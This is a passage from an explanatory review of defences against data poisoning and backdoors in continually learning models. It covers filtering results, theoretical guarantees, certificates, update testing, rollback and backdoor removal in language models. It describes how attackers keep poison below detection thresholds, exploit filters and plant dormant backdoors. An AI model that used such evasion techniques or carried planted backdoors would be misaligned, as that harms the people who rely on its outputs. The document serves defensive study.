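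| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | *BadNets* | Latent attack | CBACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 99.30 | 99.10 / 0.37 | 99.02 / 0.31 | 99.17 / 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 93.20 | 90.94 / 0.07 | 92.15 / 0.12 | 91.50 / 0.45 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks | 93.45 | 91.19 / 0.15 | 92.05 / 1.20 | 91.80 / 0.50 |

These are by far the best results in the paper, but the comparison favours the new method because it trained for six passes over the data while the others trained for one.

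A smaller experiment with three runs separates the effects of filtering and of adding separate components. On CIFAR-100 under *BadNets*, the full method had 91.2% accuracy and the attack succeeded 0.08% of the time. Without the filter and the relabelling, accuracy was 89.9% but the attack succeeded 27.5% of the time. Without separate components, the attack almost never succeeded but accuracy fell to 35.0%. The method did about as well without relabelling, so the filter provided most of the security. The separate components prevented most of the forgetting.

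The attack in that experiment was fairly weak even without the filter, so the result is little evidence of how the filter would do against stronger ones. The choice of labels may also have helped the defender. The method automatically sets aside images whose labels don't belong to the current task. In one of the paper's experiments, the attacker apparently used the label of class 0 in all five tasks, although that class belongs only to the first. The rule would then catch every poisoned image in the other four. The rule would not help the map company, which receives stop signs and speed limit signs every month.

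The filter can also fail when much of a class is poisoned. If the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of a class's images, the filter treats the two clusters as natural variation and keeps every image, unless the class is unusually large. A supplier who altered 40% of the stop-sign images in a small delivery might therefore go undetected.

Each task adds about 0.5 million parameters to a network of 86 million. Ten years of monthly updates would add about 60 million, making the network 70% larger. The method keeps no old photographs, but the company has to store a component and a set of class averages for every task.

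### What a proof can guarantee

An experiment tests a defence against particular attacks, while a proof can cover every attack of a given kind if its assumptions hold. Hu and Duan describe continual learning as a game between an attacker and a company that uses a penalty method. At each task t, the attacker alters the data, and the company chooses a matrix P_t that sets how firmly the penalty holds the weights near their old values. The new weights θ_t are those that minimise

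L_t(θ) + ½ (θ − θ_{t−1})ᵀ P_t (θ − θ_{t−1})

where L_t is the loss on the altered data. The two sides have exactly opposite goals:

min over P_t, max over a_t of R_t(θ_t), subject to E‖a_t‖² ≤ M

Here a_t is the attacker's change to the data, and M limits its average squared size in each poisoned task. R_t is the excess risk, or how much worse the model does than the best possible single model on clean data from all tasks so far. A defence succeeds if the excess risk approaches zero as the number of tasks, T, grows.

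| Number of poisoned tasks | Limit on each change (M) | Kind of change | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays below a fixed number | None | Any | Yes |
| Grows in proportion to T | Grows more slowly than T | Noise that averages to zero | Yes |
| Grows in proportion to T | Grows more slowly than T | Consistent shift | No |
| Grows in proportion to T | Grows at least as fast as T | Any | No |

Frequent attacks therefore rule out a guarantee if they shift the data consistently or make ever larger changes.

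The proof uses a very simple learner. Each task supplies one noisy measurement, y_t, of an unknown number, and the penalty reduces to a choice of how much weight to give the old estimate:

θ_t = c_t θ_{t−1} + (1 − c_t)(y_t + a_t)

with c_t between 0 and 1. Suppose the attacker adds 3 to every measurement. If the company keeps learning, the influence of its starting estimate fades and the new estimate settles 3 above the true number. The company can reduce the attacker's influence by raising c_t towards 1 quickly, but then it never fully corrects its starting estimate, which was wrong even without an attack.

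Large changes also work if they average to zero. Averaging T measurements reduces the effect of noise of size M to about M/T, so the effect never disappears if M grows as fast as T.

Hu and Duan write in their abstract that "no defense succeeds" in these cases, but their theorem covers only penalty methods. Replay would also fail in the example with the consistent shift, because every measurement contains the same error and nothing in the data reveals it. To detect it, the company would need outside information, such as photographs it took itself.

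The example also assumes that the attacker poisons every task. It rules out a guarantee against all frequent attacks, but a penalty method might still withstand an attacker who poisons at most one task in ten.

### Rare attacks and limited noise

When attacks are rare, the company can try to find the poisoned tasks and reject them. A large update is an ambiguous sign, because a clean task may be correcting a model that earlier poison had damaged. Hu and Duan remove this ambiguity by comparing the last two updates. In the simple learner with a constant c, the score is

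(θ_t − θ_{t−1}) − c(θ_{t−1} − θ_{t−2}) = (1 − c)(y_t − y_{t−1})

where y_t and y_{t−1} now include any changes by the attacker. The older state of the model, θ_{t−2}, cancels out, so the score depends only on the two latest tasks.

Suppose the right value is 0 and c is 0.5. One model starts at 8 because of earlier poison, and two clean tasks move it to 4 and then 2. Another starts at 0, stays at 0 after a clean task, and moves to 2 after a poisoned one. Both final updates have a size of 2, but the score is −2 − 0.5 × (−4) = 0 for the first model and 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 2 for the second, so only the second raises an alarm.

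After an alarm, the company discards the two latest updates, because the score doesn't show which task was at fault. If the alarm came in June, it would discard May's update too. The full method stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, which is 300 million for 10,000 weights and 3 trillion for a million. Approximations can reduce this to a small multiple of p.

Hu and Duan prove that the remaining error after K poisoned tasks is at most proportional to K²/(εT), where ε is the accepted probability of any false alarm. The proof assumes a linear model and an attacker who alters only labels. It also requires that every feature the model needs keeps appearing in a fixed share of the tasks.

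This guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With ten poisoned tasks (K = 10), K²/T is 1 after 100 tasks (T = 100) and 0.01 after 10,000. A company that updates its model monthly would need more than 800 years to reach 10,000 tasks, and one that updates every five hours would need almost six years.

The results were more encouraging in the 100-task experiments, where the method found all ten poisoned tasks on both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. The alarm used a rule of thumb, comparing each score with the recent average, instead of the threshold from the proof.

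If nearly every task contains poison, rejecting poisoned tasks would leave the company with almost nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan's other defence keeps all the tasks and assumes each may contain noise that averages to zero. Such noise can't steer the model towards a chosen answer, but it can slow learning, especially when the attacker concentrates it on features that the data reveal only weakly. The defence adjusts the penalty to make the model less sensitive to noise in its most vulnerable features.

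The proof that this defence speeds up learning covers only the case where the same features remain the most vulnerable throughout. On CIFAR-100, the defended model learned faster under attack than one with elastic weight consolidation. The defence probably slows adaptation when a protected feature really does change. Hu and Duan's analysis doesn't measure this slowdown, because it assumes that the right answer stays the same from task to task.

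Neither guarantee rules out a backdoor. Excess risk measures errors on clean data, and a model with a backdoor may make almost none.

### Certificates against attackers who adapt

A certificate is a calculated upper limit on the damage an attacker can do. Earlier certificates mostly assumed that the attacker chooses all the poison before training starts. In 2025, Bose, Lessard and colleagues calculated limits for dynamic poisoning, where the attacker can choose new poison as training proceeds.

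Such a limit can hold whatever strategy the attacker uses. For example, suppose a model estimates an average from values between −10 and 10, and the attacker may replace a random 1% of them. Each replacement can change a value by at most 20, even if the attacker chooses it in response to the current estimate. In the long run, the attacker can therefore shift the expected estimate by at most 0.2.

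Bose and colleagues demonstrated their certificates on estimating an average and on sorting examples into two categories. A certificate applies only to the learning rule and attacker's budget used to calculate it, so these results don't limit the harm to a deep image network or a language model. A certificate limits how much harm an attacker can do, though some harm may remain forever, while Hu and Duan's guarantees concern whether the harm eventually disappears.

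### Testing every update

Companies can take precautions without knowing which attack to expect. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre publishes *Machine learning principles*, which advises people who build and run machine-learning systems. *Machine learning principles* uses "continual learning" to mean any case in which data collected during operation change a model's behaviour. This is broader than the definition most researchers use, and would include a company retraining a model from scratch on its customers' data.

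The NCSC advises companies to treat a retrained model as a new model, and says updates may need to be tested as rigorously as the original release. It also sees a security benefit in continual learning, because a changing model is a "moving target". Kim and Lee's experiments suggest that this benefit may be small, since altered images made for an early version often fooled a much later one.

Under this advice, the map company would run June's model alongside May's in an isolated environment, or give it to a small group of users first. The company would release the model only if it met set targets, and a person would investigate if it behaved very differently from earlier versions.

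If a company compares each monthly update only with the previous month's model and accepts a drop of up to one percentage point, accuracy could fall by 12 points in a year without triggering an alarm. Comparing each update with the original model as well would reveal the decline.

These tests, like Cursor's, will usually miss a backdoor. They can catch induced forgetting, but only if the company has test images from a trusted source for every old task.

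Testing also slows the company down. Infosecurity Magazine's article on the NCSC's advice, *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, notes that companies have to reassess security with every new version, which could mean several times a day. If testing takes six hours and a new model arrives every five, the company has to test versions in parallel or release fewer. An earlier edition of the advice, the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), allows lighter testing for updates that affect only one copy of a model.

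The NCSC also recommends keeping records of where data came from and who changed it. With such records, the map company could find every update that used a dishonest supplier's photographs. It could also keep a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal later tampering with its store of old examples. But neither measure shows whether a photograph was already poisoned when it arrived.

### Going back to an earlier version

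Saved models take little storage space. An image network with 86 million parameters is about 350 megabytes, so ten years of monthly versions would need roughly 40 gigabytes. The NCSC recommends being able to return to an older version after an incident.

Rollback works only if the company can identify a version from before the attack. Suppose it discovers in August that a certain sticker makes its classifier misread stop signs. It can test the sticker on each saved version and find the first one that misreads the signs. But an earlier version may already have been poisoned, because some backdoors stay dormant until a later update activates them. It is safer to restore the last version saved before the suspect supplier's first delivery, but the company needs good records to find it. If the model it originally downloaded already contained the backdoor, none of its saved versions is clean.

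Choosing which earlier version to restore is even harder when a company suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. Every version may pass the ordinary tests, so the results give no reason to trust one over another. The company may have to go back further than necessary and lose more of what the model has learned.

Periodic retraining from scratch gives the company another model it can go back to. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* notes that full retraining can take more computation than small updates, but may produce a model without the biases that build up over a series of updates. It reports that many organisations retrain fully every month or year and make smaller updates in between for urgent changes. Full retraining removes damage that exists only in the old weights, but it does not remove poisoned photographs from the collection.

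Newer methods try to repair a model without returning to an earlier version. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), describes several for language models. One finds the directions in which a backdoor acts within the small set of weights that fine-tuning added, and removes those directions. It lowered attack success from almost 100% to below 10%. Another directs the malicious behaviour into a separate block during training, so that developers can switch the block off before release. It reduced attack success from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests, but developers have to apply it before the model trains on poisoned data.

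The remaining method needs no clean copy and no knowledge of the trigger. Researchers make several copies of the suspect model and train each to respond to a different trigger they choose. They look for components that change in the same way across the copies, suppress those components in the suspect model, and then restore its other abilities with brief ordinary training.

Antipov describes no tests in which the repaired models went on learning. A few poisoned examples in a later update might revive the backdoor, as they did after the three defences that Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested.

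### Attackers who know the defence

Few of these defences have been tested against attackers who knew about them. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* acknowledges that its experiments don't cover attackers who make poisoned images resemble clean ones, and that this tactic could weaken its filter. Pawlak and colleagues tested their detector only against attackers who knew nothing about the model. The NCSC's general advice is that companies should review their filters regularly because attackers may find ways around them.

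Hu and Duan's theoretical guarantee for rare attacks covers an informed attacker who keeps every change just below the alarm threshold, because a fixed number of such small changes can do only limited damage in the long run. Their experiments don't test this strategy, since every attack they include produces a clear peak in the score.

A defence can be useful even if an informed attacker can evade it, as long as evading it weakens the attack. Pawlak and colleagues found that milder image corruption did less damage, so a supplier who corrupted images lightly to avoid detection would achieve less. In Zhu, Guo and colleagues' experiments on accumulating poison, an attacker who knew of the defence and tried to avoid it caused a drop of about 5 points instead of 30.

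Backdoors may not involve the same tradeoff. The latent attack by Guo and colleagues was almost as successful after they adapted it to two existing defences. However, their attacker controlled the training of a whole task. None of these studies ran the equivalent test with a supplier who knows the company's defences but can only send photographs.
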